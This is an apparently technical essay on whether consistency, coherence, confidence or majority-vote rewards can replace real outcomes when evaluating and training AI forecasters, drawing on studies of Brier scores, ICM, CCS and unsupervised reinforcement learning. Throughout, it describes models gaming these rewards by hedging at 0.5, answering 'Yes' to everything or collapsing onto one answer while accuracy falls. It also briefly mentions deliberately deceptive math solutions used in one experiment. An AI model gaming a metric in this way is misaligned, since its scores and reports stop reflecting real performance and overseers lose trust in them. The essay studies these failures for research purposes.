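| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.10 | 1.30 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Moving from (0.9, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2) lowers the penalty by 0.02 whichever outcome occurs, and so does moving from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5), even though the second move is toward a hedge. Both original pairs sum to 1.2, and the guaranteed reduction is half the square of the excess over 1, or 0.2²/2. This reduction does not depend on how informative the forecasts are about the weather.

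The proof can be shown on a graph with the report for rain on one axis and the report for no rain on the other. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent reports form the straight line between them. The total Brier loss is the squared distance from the report to the actual outcome. Moving a report that lies off the line to the nearest point on it shortens the distance to both ends. Moving a report along the line brings it closer to one end but farther from the other, so no coherent forecast has a lower loss than another under both outcomes.

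For more events, Predd and colleagues replace the line with the set of all weighted averages of the possible truths. For other scores, they replace squared distance with a more general measure called a Bregman divergence. Their proof assumes that the total loss is the sum of the losses for each event, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that much weaker conditions are enough.

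Under the logarithmic score, the best repair is guaranteed to improve a forecaster's score by exactly the arbitrage measure V. V therefore measures only the part of the forecaster's loss that is certain whatever the outcomes. In the table, a forecaster who believes 0.8 expects a total loss of 0.34 from the incoherent pair (0.9, 0.3) and 0.50 from the coherent hedge, but a consistency score ranks the hedge first.

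The guarantee also applies only to the total error. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who assigns 0.40 to a candidate winning by at least 1 percent and 0.50 to the candidate winning by at least 5 percent. The second event implies the first, so the forecasts are incoherent, and the smallest repair moves both to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the repair reduces the combined error but makes the first forecast, which was correct, less accurate.

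Yuan and colleagues applied this kind of repair to forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and improved the Brier score on the original questions by only 2.8 percent. When they gave GPT-5.1 its own forecasts and asked it to reconcile them, the violations disappeared but the Brier score got 4 percent worse. Their best method, which used a second model trained partly on resolved outcomes, improved the score by 9.3 percent. Training that model without a consistency penalty gave about the same gain in accuracy.

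### Why hedging can beat honesty

Honest and hedged forecasts tie on these checks only if all reports are exact. Suppose instead that someone believes the chance of rain is 0.8, and each of their reports contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their reports for rain and no rain then sum to 1 plus two errors. The expected squared violation is the sum of the two variances:

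0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005

A forecaster who always answers 0.5 makes no random errors and has no consistency violations. Under the Brier score, the honest forecaster's random errors would add 0.005 to the expected total loss on the two questions, while answering 0.5 on both would add 0.18. A consistency penalty counts the loss from random errors but not the loss from hedging.

Moving both reports only halfway toward 0.5 also helps. For example, (0.9, 0.3), which sums to 1.2, becomes (0.7, 0.4), which sums to 1.1. This halves the excess and cuts the squared violation to a quarter. Pushing forecasts away from 0.5 can make violations worse. When Yuan and colleagues did this to GPT-5.1's forecasts, violations of the rule that the probabilities of exhaustive alternatives must sum to 1 rose by 28 percent.

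The arbitrage measure makes hedging more attractive still, because it penalizes the same discrepancy more heavily near 0 and 1. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 sum to 1.1 and have a V of 0.010. Answers of 0.95 and 0.15 also sum to 1.1, but their V is 0.030, about three times as large. For small discrepancies,

V ≈ (a + b − 1)² / (4m(1 − m))

where m is the average of the two probabilities that the answers imply for the event, a and 1 − b. With the random errors above, the honest forecaster's V averages about 0.008. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about a quarter of this forecaster's pairs exceed the threshold of 0.01.

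Paleka and colleagues had a good reason to choose a measure that penalizes inconsistency more heavily when answers are confident. A simple distance, such as the one Fluri and colleagues used, treats answers of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation the same as answers of 0.89 and 0.01, because both sums are 0.1 away from 1. The second pair implies both an 89 percent and a 99 percent chance of the same event, or an 11 percent and a 1 percent chance that it fails to happen, which is arguably a more serious disagreement. Andrews's betting penalty, which limits the total stake, also depends only on the sum's distance from 1 for a negation pair. Either measure would remove the extra penalty on confident answers, but a constant 0.5 would still have no violation.

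The extra penalty matters less if random errors shrink as forecasts approach 0 or 1. Paleka and colleagues assume this in their second measure, which models a forecaster who simulates the world many times and reports how often the event occurs. The variance of that forecaster's error is proportional to p(1 − p), so the expected V is about the same for every belief, but it is still positive, whereas the hedger's V is zero.

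Li and colleagues found that one of their two models, Jev, was much less consistent when its answers were near 0.5. Jev is a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation should sum to 1, but they missed by an average of 0.142 when it gave the statement a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. The average miss was only 0.018 when that probability was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. For Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with downloadable weights, the two averages differed little, at 0.296 and 0.272, when the researchers read the probabilities from the model's first word. The hedger's advantage comes from giving a fixed answer, and an honest forecaster whose beliefs are near 0.5 does not share it.

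Models differ in how much of their inconsistency is random. Yuan and colleagues averaged ten separate GPT-5.1 runs and cut the squared negation error from 0.047 to 0.011. If the errors in different runs are independent, these figures imply that about 85 percent of the single-run squared error was random, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.14 per answer, nearly three times the value in the example above. Jev's average violation was about five times what variation between repeated runs would produce, and much of it came from a steady bias. Jev assigned an average probability of 0.38 to statements that a particular label applied, when coherence requires an average of one third. A fixed, coherent set of answers avoids both kinds of inconsistency.

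Honest forecasters can also reduce their violations. They can average more runs to reduce random error, and they can pass the negation check exactly by calculating the answer to one question from their answer to its opposite. Fluri and colleagues tried something similar by having GPT-4 write out the opposite question and answer both together. Large negation violations fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent of cases, but large paraphrase violations rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent. Answering 50 percent to every question avoids this tradeoff and requires no extra runs.

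Training a model only for consistency can make it give the same answer to every question. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answers yes-or-no questions about medical images. In an early experiment, the researchers trained it only to give matching answers to different wordings of a question, expecting it to settle on the correct ones. After one pass through the training data, it answered "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell from 84 percent to about 50 percent. The researchers fixed this by adding an accuracy term, which requires true labels, to the training objective.

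## Why do consistency scores track accuracy among existing models?

Training a model only for consistency can ruin its accuracy, as happened with the medical image model. But among models not trained for consistency, the more consistent ones usually forecast better. Researchers have also trained models for a broader kind of coherence, without any labels, and matched the results of training on correct answers. The last two findings seem to contradict the argument so far.

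### The 2024 correlations

Paleka and colleagues tested 15 forecasters built from 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Some had instructions to reason step by step before answering. One set of questions had 242 from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and the other had 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. All of them resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. The researchers compared each forecaster's Brier score with its average arbitrage violation on each of the ten checks.

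A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters also tended to have worse Brier scores. The last column shows which checks a constant forecast of 0.5 passes.

| Measure | Platform questions | News questions | Does a constant 0.5 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
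| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | No |
| Errors on a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 | Not applicable |

The conditional check's scores correlate closely with accuracy on both question sets, while the negation check's correlation changes sign between them. On the news questions, the three checks that a constant 0.5 fails have the three highest correlations. This may be because these checks require adding or multiplying probabilities, so a forecaster can't pass them by giving similar answers to everything. But the pattern is weaker on the platform questions, and the sample has only 15 forecasters. Even if they were all independent, a measured correlation of 0.60 would be compatible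 with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.85.

Some of the correlation reflects general ability. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. For comparison, they correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The ten consistency checks combined correlate only slightly more strongly with Brier scores than the MMLU error rates do, although the conditional check correlates much more strongly.

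The sample also contained no deliberate hedgers. Paleka and colleagues reasonably excluded forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5, because including very bad forecasters would have made their result look stronger. But the fair-coin hedger from the previous section would have scored 0.25 on the basic questions with no consistency violations, so it would have been the most consistent forecaster in the study and among the least accurate.

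### Nine agents in 2026

*The best forecasters agree with themselves*, a more recent study by FutureSearch, found a tighter relationship. It compares nine agents, each a language model that researches a question for several minutes before forecasting. All nine answered the same 1,430 yes-or-no questions. The questions had already resolved, but the agents could search only a frozen copy of the web from before the outcomes were known. FutureSearch's leaderboard for this benchmark dates the evaluations to June through August 2026.

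According to FutureSearch, leading agents rarely fail the basic logical checks, so it looks for subtler conflicts. Suppose an agent gives an 8 percent chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7 percent chance that it invades Austria. These forecasts are coherent, but they imply that if Russia invades any such country, there is an 88 percent chance that Austria is among the targets. FutureSearch uses a reviewing model to find and correct such oddities, here by raising the first forecast a little and lowering the second a lot. An agent's inconsistency score is the average size of these corrections per question, in percentage points.

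Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. The most accurate agent, built on Claude Opus 5, needed the least repair, at 0.96 points per question, and the least accurate, built on Claude Sonnet 5, needed the most, at 2.04 points. Of the 36 pairs of agents, 26 differed significantly in their consistency scores and 22 in their Brier scores.

FutureSearch notes that an agent that answered 50 percent to every question would be perfectly consistent but useless. If a tenth agent did this, it would rank first for consistency and last for accuracy, and the rank correlation would fall from 0.85 to about 0.35. A second such agent would bring the correlation close to zero.

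In practice, the reviewing model might well reject such an agent's forecasts. A 50 percent chance that Russia invades another European country and a 50 percent chance that it invades Austria imply that any such invasion would include Austria. The model can reject this implication using its background knowledge of Russia and Austria. That knowledge is a reference signal, so this consistency score does not depend on the forecasts alone.

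The repairs' effect on accuracy supports this reading. Logic alone guarantees an improvement only when the original forecasts are incoherent, and many of these were coherent. Yet the repairs improved the Brier scores of all nine agents, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031, and four of the gains were statistically significant. Among the forecasts that changed, the average gain was 0.0048. The extra accuracy presumably came from the reviewer's knowledge, including what it learned by reading the agent's other forecasts together.

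Yuan and colleagues found something similar with the second model they trained to reconcile GPT-5.1's forecasts. It improved the Brier score by 9.3 percent when given GPT-5.1's written reasoning but by only 2.7 percent without it, about the same as a purely logical repair.

A reviewer can also be wrong. An agent with good evidence of a threat to Austria in particular would look inconsistent to a reviewer that lacked that evidence, and a hedger could pass by giving forecasts the reviewer considers ordinary.

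FutureSearch has a commercial interest in the result because its forecasting product includes the same repair step. FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* promotes the step as a way to improve accuracy for a few dollars per benchmark run. Its documentation advises users to switch the step off when they run one question several times, because it pulls later runs toward earlier ones. With the step on, agreement between those runs would be weak evidence that any of them was right.

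### From a ranking to a reward

Consistency scores can help rank forecasters that nobody has optimized for consistency. Existing models acquired most of their knowledge in pretraining, not from a reward for consistency. Knowing more about an event tends to make a model's answers about it both more accurate and more consistent.

A reward for consistency reinforces anything that reduces violations, whether or not it comes from knowledge. Learning more about the world is one way to reduce them, but moving every answer toward a default is much easier. Repeated selection can have the same effect. FutureSearch plans to make consistency a regular part of its evaluations, and a developer who kept only the changes that raised the consistency score would also be optimizing for it, though more slowly.

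Paleka and colleagues tested the effect of directly making a forecaster more consistent. Their system, ArbitrageForecaster, does this without training. It takes a question, generates related ones, asks GPT-4o-mini to forecast each, and calculates the coherent prices that would earn a trader the largest guaranteed profit. It then returns the price for the original question as the new forecast. The system can repeat this process on its own output, and the table gives the results after four rounds on the news questions.

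| Check used for the repair | Violation of that check | Violation of the conditional check | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.062 → 0.131 | 0.185 → 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.062 → 0.071 | 0.185 → 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.062 → 0.077 | 0.185 → 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.062 → 0.040 | 0.185 → 0.173 |

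Every version became more consistent on the checks it used. Repairing negation nearly eliminated negation violations, but it doubled violations of the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate. The paraphrase and expected evidence versions became somewhat more accurate. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method does not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks.

The way the repairs are calculated helps explain the mixed results. For a paraphrase, the repaired forecast is the average of two answers to the same question, measured in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Averaging cancels some random error, which improves accuracy whatever its effect on consistency. Yuan and colleagues improved GPT-5.1's Brier score by 6.6 percent just by averaging ten runs. For negation, the repair averages the original answer with the one implied by the answer to the opposite question.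 If GPT-4o-mini is worse at forecasting negated questions, this adds some of that extra error to the original forecast.

Paleka and colleagues warn that training a model for consistency could "Goodhart" the consistency score. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their experiment, the negation repair improved consistency but worsened accuracy, even without training.

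### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest case for coherence as a training target, but its method uses much more than logical rules. The method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives a pretrained model a set of unlabeled claims, such as proposed solutions to math problems, and searches for the true/false labels that fit together best. The researchers then fine-tune the model on those labels.

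ICM scores a set of labels by the formula

U = αP − I

The term P measures mutual predictability. For each claim, the pretrained model receives all the other claims with their labels and assigns a probability to that claim's label. P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. It is high when the labels seem to follow a single concept that the model can detect, such as mathematical correctness. I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labeled true, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

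Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, or returns to an earlier one, and chooses the label that the model finds more likely given the rest.
3. It resolves any contradictions this creates by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less often as the search goes on, so that it doesn't get stuck early.

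Models fine-tuned on ICM's labels did about as well as or better than models trained on correct or human labels. On grade-school math solutions, they reached 77.0 percent accuracy, compared with 78.1 percent for models trained on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, they reached 90.9 percent, compared with 92.0 percent. On judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless, they reached 68.0 percent, compared with 65.5 percent for models trained on human labels. Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched one trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding.

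ICM did no better than guessing on a task designed to be impossible. The task was to predict which of two poems would appeal to an imagined person who prefers poems that mention the sun, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. The pretrained model judged the poems by standards it had learned in pretraining, and the unlabeled poems contained no information about this person's taste.

### What supplies the information?

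ICM's information comes from the pretrained model. Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Labeling them false, true, false, true is logically consistent, and so is labeling them true, false, true, false. ICM scores the first set higher because the pretrained model has learned from human writing what "harmless" means.

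*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the joint probability that the pretrained model gives them. ICM's mutual predictability is a similar measure. With logarithms to base 2, negative coherence is the number of bits needed to describe the answers using the model's predictions, so more coherent answers have shorter descriptions.

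Short descriptions matter because they limit overfitting, in which a model fits its labeled examples but does badly on new ones. Suppose a set of answers takes B bits to describe, and N randomly chosen questions have known answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy on those N questions differs from the accuracy on all questions by at most

√((2B + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / (2N))

With 1,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.32 for a 100-bit description and 0.11 for a 10-bit one. Favoring coherence is thus a form of regularization, a penalty that discourages overfitting. But the formula gives no guarantee when N, the number of labeled questions, is zero.

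Qiu and colleagues argue that, in practice, the labels are already built into the pretrained model, so they describe the full process as semi-supervised even though the coherence step uses no new labels. They prove that a lower bound on accuracy is highest when coherence is measured with the model closest to the distribution that generated the true answers. A pretrained language model is a natural candidate. They caution that the bound concerns the worst case and that they have not experimentally compared coherence with other forms of regularization.

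This account fits the impossibility proof. Once the pretrained model is fixed, the ICM score depends only on the questions and the labels, so a forecaster's private evidence cannot change which labels score best. If the model has learned that dark clouds usually mean rain, ICM can draw that knowledge out. But if a forecaster has seen a radar image that the model was not given, the score does not reward using it. The pretrained model is like a judge who may know less than the forecaster.

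Qiu and colleagues argue that most consistent but false sets of answers contradict what the model learned in pretraining and therefore score badly, though they leave open whether this is enough to ensure that the most coherent answers are true. In one experiment, a small model evaluated GPT-5's solutions to math problems, some of them deliberately wrong but convincing. The small model assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it evaluated them one at a time, but the honest solutions scored higher on a measure of how well solutions to related problems predicted one another.

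Labels can also be coherent but track the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several label-free methods, including a less compute-intensive stand-in for ICM, on political statements that varied in both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by leaning, even when the prompt was about accuracy. Leaning was more prominent to the model, and labels based on it were highly consistent with each other.

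Pushing too hard for coherence causes other problems. Qiu and colleagues had a small Llama model repeatedly revise its answers to 100 math problems in light of one another. Accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent after 40 rounds, but the best round in each run averaged 45.9 percent. Some of that gap is luck, since picking the best of 40 noisy rounds inflates the score. Early versions of the procedure sometimes collapsed onto a narrow set of answers, so the researchers mixed in samples from the original model. They also recommend stopping when accuracy begins to fall, but detecting the fall requires some known answers.

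### Hedging when every label is true or false

ICM allows only two labels, so a model cannot hedge by answering 0.5. A model that assigns rain a probability of 0.8 must label "it will rain" true, and one that assigns it 0.5 must still choose true or false.

The safe default then becomes giving every claim the same label, which makes each label easy to predict from the rest. When Wen and colleagues removed the rule against contradictions, all claims got the same label almost every time on the response-comparison task, but rarely on TruthfulQA. The rule prevents this in the comparison task because "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" must receive opposite labels. The rule is weaker on TruthfulQA, where it forbids labeling two different answers true but allows labeling everything false.

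The same default could return if a version of ICM allowed probabilities as labels. After a hundred claims labeled "50 percent", a pretrained model would probably predict "50 percent" for the next one too, so the set would score well on mutual predictability. Those labels would also satisfy a rule that the probabilities of opposite claims sum to 1.

Forced labels remove the option of hedging but encourage exaggeration. Suppose a model believes each of 100 claims with probability 0.8 and labels them all true. Fine-tuning on these labels pushes its probabilities toward 1, whereas resolved outcomes would have labeled about 20 of the claims false. At a belief of 0.8, reporting 1 has an expected Brier loss of 0.20, which is still lower than the 0.25 from reporting 0.5. At a belief of 0.6, the expected loss from reporting 1 rises to 0.40, while the loss from reporting 0.5 stays at 0.25. Reporting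 1 therefore does better than reporting 0.5 only for beliefs above 0.75, and reporting 0 does better only for beliefs below 0.25.

Wen and colleagues measured accuracy, which counts correct labels and ignores the model's confidence. Their results show that coherence can recover much of a pretrained model's information about which claims are true, but leave open whether the fine-tuned model still reports 0.8 when its own estimate is 0.8.

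## Can rewarding confidence replace the missing outcomes?

Internal Coherence Maximization rules out a report of 0.5 by allowing only true and false labels. A scorer could instead accept any probability and reward reports far from 0.5. Several training methods do something like this, and some of them make models more accurate. But a reward for confidence pushes reports toward 0 or 1 whether the forecaster is hedging or honestly uncertain.

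### Scoring a forecast against itself

The simplest stand-in for the weather is a random draw from the forecast. If the forecaster reports r, the scorer spins a wheel that lands on "rain" with probability r and computes the Brier score from the result. The expected loss is

r(1 − r)² + (1 − r)r² = r(1 − r)

This is the same outcome-free loss as before, so every forecaster does best to claim certainty, whatever they believe.

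A developer might instead use the draws as training labels and move the model's forecast a small step toward each result. If each step covers 1 percent of the distance, a forecast of 0.8 rises by 0.002 on 80 percent of draws and falls by 0.008 on the other 20 percent, so the average change is zero. But the random steps accumulate until the forecast is so close to 0 or 1 that the draws almost always match it. Without any new information about rain, a model that starts at 0.8 ends up near 1 with probability 0.8 and near 0 with probability 0.2.

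With the logarithmic score, the expected loss when outcomes are drawn from the forecast itself is the forecast's entropy, which also falls to zero for reports of 0 and 1. Minimizing entropy is an old technique in machine learning. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) cites a 2004 method by Grandvalet and Bengio that trained classifiers on a mix of labeled and unlabeled examples and penalized uncertain predictions on the unlabeled ones. This makes sense for telling cats from dogs, where nearly every picture has a clear answer and the labeled examples show which is which. But tomorrow's weather may be uncertain even to the best possible forecaster. Other researchers have instead penalized predictions for having too little entropy.

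### Contrast-Consistent Search

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) combines a reward for confidence with a consistency check. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* as a way to find out what a language model knows even when its written answers are wrong. It works on yes-or-no questions:

1. It turns each question into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with the answer "No".
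2. It records the model's activations for each statement. It then subtracts the average over all statements with the same answer, so that the difference between the words "Yes" and "No" doesn't drown out the difference between true and false.
3. A probe converts the activations for each statement into a probability that the statement is true.
4. The method adjusts the probe, but not the model, to minimize a loss averaged over all the questions.

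If the probe gives a probability of a to the "Yes" statement and b to the "No" statement, the loss is

(a + b − 1)² + min(a, b)²

The first term is a negation check, and as Burns and colleagues point out, a probe could pass it by giving 0.5 to every statement. The second is a confidence term, which is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. (It doesn't work alone either, since a probe could then give 0 to both statements.)

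When the two probabilities sum to 1, only the confidence term remains. It is 0.5² = 0.25 for a report of 0.5, 0.2² = 0.04 for a report of 0.8, and 0 for a report of 1. These are the Brier losses those reports would receive if it rained. The confidence term scores each forecast as if the answer with the higher probability had turned out true.

The table compares these losses with the expected Brier loss under real outcomes.

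| Report | Real outcomes, belief 0.8 | Real outcomes, belief 0.5 | Draws from the report, any belief | CCS loss, any belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

With real outcomes, the best report in the table is 0.8 for one forecaster and 0.5 for the other, but in the last two columns it is 1 for both.

Burns and colleagues describe the confidence term as a second consistency rule, the law of excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false. Requiring confidence is reasonable when the question is whether 22 + 59 equals 237. But a forecaster can give rain tomorrow a 0.8 chance without contradicting logic, even though it will either rain or not.

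CCS worked fairly well on questions with definite answers. Its accuracy averaged 71.2 percent across ten datasets, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues tried to mislead one model, UnifiedQA, by first showing it a series of questions with wrong answers. The accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but CCS still reached 83.8 percent.

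These results were possible because the probe is too simple to push the probability for each question to 0 or 1 separately. It relies on a single direction in the activations that must sharply divide the statements in every pair. Truth is one feature that does so, but others can too, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) warns that the most prominent one may not be the knowledge researchers are looking for. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout also leaves the loss of a consistent probe unchanged, so Burns and colleagues reported whichever labeling was more accurate. They left calibrated probabilities and questions without clear-cut answers to future work.

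### Majority votes and entropy rewards

Newer methods change the model itself through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In majority voting, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. Entropy rewards don't need a vote, because the model earns them for being less uncertain about each word it writes.

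He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) catalog ten such rewards in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which normally go to answers that a program can check.) They argue that all ten sharpen the model's initial preferences, which helps if the model tends to favor correct answers and hurts if it doesn't.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates the effect for a vote of three. Suppose that each time a model answers a question, it says "rain" with probability p and "dry" otherwise. Training acts on the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). In the simplest version, a rewarded "rain" pushes the log odds up in proportion to 1 − p, and a rewarded "dry" pushes them down in proportion to p. When the answers split two to one, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average, so only unanimous votes contribute. The average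 push is

p³(1 − p) − (1 − p)³p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The average push is positive if p is above one half and negative if p is below it, so the model moves toward whichever answer it already favors. At exactly one half it is zero, but a few chance majorities will soon tip the model to one side.

Suppose instead that the developer knows the weather and rewards each answer that matches it. If it rains with probability q, the average push is

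p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

The two formulas differ only in the last factor, where majority voting uses the model's own p instead of the real frequency q. The table shows both for q = 0.8.

| How often the model says "rain" | Push from a vote of three | Push from real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.084 | +0.126 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.150 |
| 0.8 | +0.096 | +0.096 |

A model that starts at 0.3 moves toward the right answer with real outcomes and away from it with votes.

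Real outcomes don't stop the model at 0.8 either, because the push in the last column stays positive until the model always says "rain". *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) finds that rewarding correct answers makes models severely overconfident, even though this training uses true labels. Like the zero-one score, this reward depends only on whether each answer is right, so true labels lead to calibrated forecasts only if the developer also uses a proper score.

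Majority voting doesn't discourage hedging when the answer is a probability. A model that answers "50 percent" every time gets the full reward, because all of its answers agree. Entropy rewards don't discourage hedging either, because they measure how certain the model is about which words to write, and a model can be entirely certain about writing "50 percent".

Once training by majority vote has settled on an answer, that answer rarely changes. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three language models this way on multiple-choice questions, and counted a question as decided when one answer reached a probability of 0.95. In the question sets trained for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions later switched answers. When two answers started out close, random variation in the early votes helped determine which one won. A model that starts out giving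 "rain" and "dry" similar probabilities therefore becomes nearly certain of one of them, partly by luck.

Taking more samples doesn't correct a model that favors the wrong answer. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40 percent of the time, a majority vote of three samples is wrong 65 percent of the time and a vote of 101 is wrong about 98 percent of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this error from random variation in the vote. More samples reduce the random variation, but a developer generally needs outside information to identify a wrong majority, which can look as decisive as a right one.

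### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues compared training on majority-vote answers with training on correct answers, using a small Qwen model and about 17,000 math problems. At first, the model trained on votes matched or sometimes beat the one trained on correct answers on three sets of competition problems. Later, its answers increasingly agreed with one another but became less accurate. The researchers also varied the training settings for five rewards, and performance eventually declined under nearly every combination. Even the most stable settings they found led to collapse after about 1,000 training steps.

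In another experiment, they trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. For 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. For the other three, it changed whether the model's top answer was correct.

Some rewards also introduced safe defaults that could make the model look confident without solving the problem. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the words in a response, which favored very short responses. Rewards that averaged entropy over all the words favored repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), entropy rewards are informative only when the model already gives a useful amount of probability to good solutions and its confidence tracks correctness on the questions at hand.

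Whether training stayed stable depended on the number of training problems. He and colleagues trained the model for 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the reward rose while accuracy fell. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, and training collapsed in every run with 512 problems and in none with 32. They suggest that a model can memorize answers to a few problems without changing its general behavior. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained model's outputs and the original model's was only about half as large after training on 32 problems as after training on 512.

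Small sets are common because developers sometimes adapt a model to the very problems they want it to solve. When He and colleagues adapted a model to 40 competition problems without giving it the answers, the model improved on those problems and on a separate set, and did not collapse.

### How a shared bias spreads

Ding explains the effect of training-set size through the parameters that all questions share. In Ding's model, the log odds for question i are

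uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ is specific to the question, v is a general tendency toward one answer, such as saying "yes", and λ is the strength of its influence. With N questions, each uᵢ gets only 1/N of the training, but every question contributes to v.

If half of the questions lean toward "yes" and half toward "no", their pushes on v cancel. But chance variation in the votes will leave a slight imbalance, which tilts every question toward the same answer and so affects the next votes. The tilt grows while the model is uncertain, with probabilities between about 0.21 and 0.79, and stops growing once the model has become confident in its answer to each question. That takes longer when there are more questions, so the tilt has more time to flip the ones that lean the other way.

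The number of questions at which collapse sets in is approximately

C / (λ² ln(F*/F))

Here F is the initial push from the voting formula, F* is the push's largest possible value (about 0.096), and C is a constant, about 2.6 in Ding's simulations. If λ is 0.1 and the model starts with a probability of about 0.62 for its favored answer to each question, F is about 0.058 and the formula gives a threshold of roughly 510 questions, compared with 536 in the simulations.

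In simulations below the threshold, accuracy stayed near its starting level. In those that collapsed, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question. Its self-assessed reward reached 0.999 while its accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.50, no better than guessing. The medical image model that answered "Yes" to everything failed in a similar way.

Ding also used majority votes to train a small neural network to compare sums of digits. A version with essentially no shared tendency never collapsed, but adding one back caused collapse. Ding then tried a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced overall. The bonus kept the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because its answers followed another pattern unrelated to the task.

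The theory was less successful at predicting which networks would collapse. Its best predictions were right in 71 percent of cases, no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse. Ding did not test pretrained language models.

### Questions without a definite answer

If a question has no correct answer, a confident answer is clearly a mistake. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to math problems with political value judgments, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give high scores to correct math solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and intermediate scores to the political claims.

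They measured relative confidence as

½ Var(math scores) / Var(all scores)

where the two kinds of items have equal weight in the denominator. This is close to 100 percent if the math scores are spread widely and the political scores cluster in the middle. It is 50 percent if both kinds of scores have the same distribution. All the methods that lacked labels for these items, including CCS, came in below 60 percent. Some of them separated correct from incorrect math solutions quite well, so poor performance on the math does not explain the result.

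The artificial mixture may partly explain this. CCS, for example, tended to give the two kinds of items different average scores, which lowers the measure even without overconfidence. A probe trained with labels did better, but its labels set the target for the political claims at 0.5.

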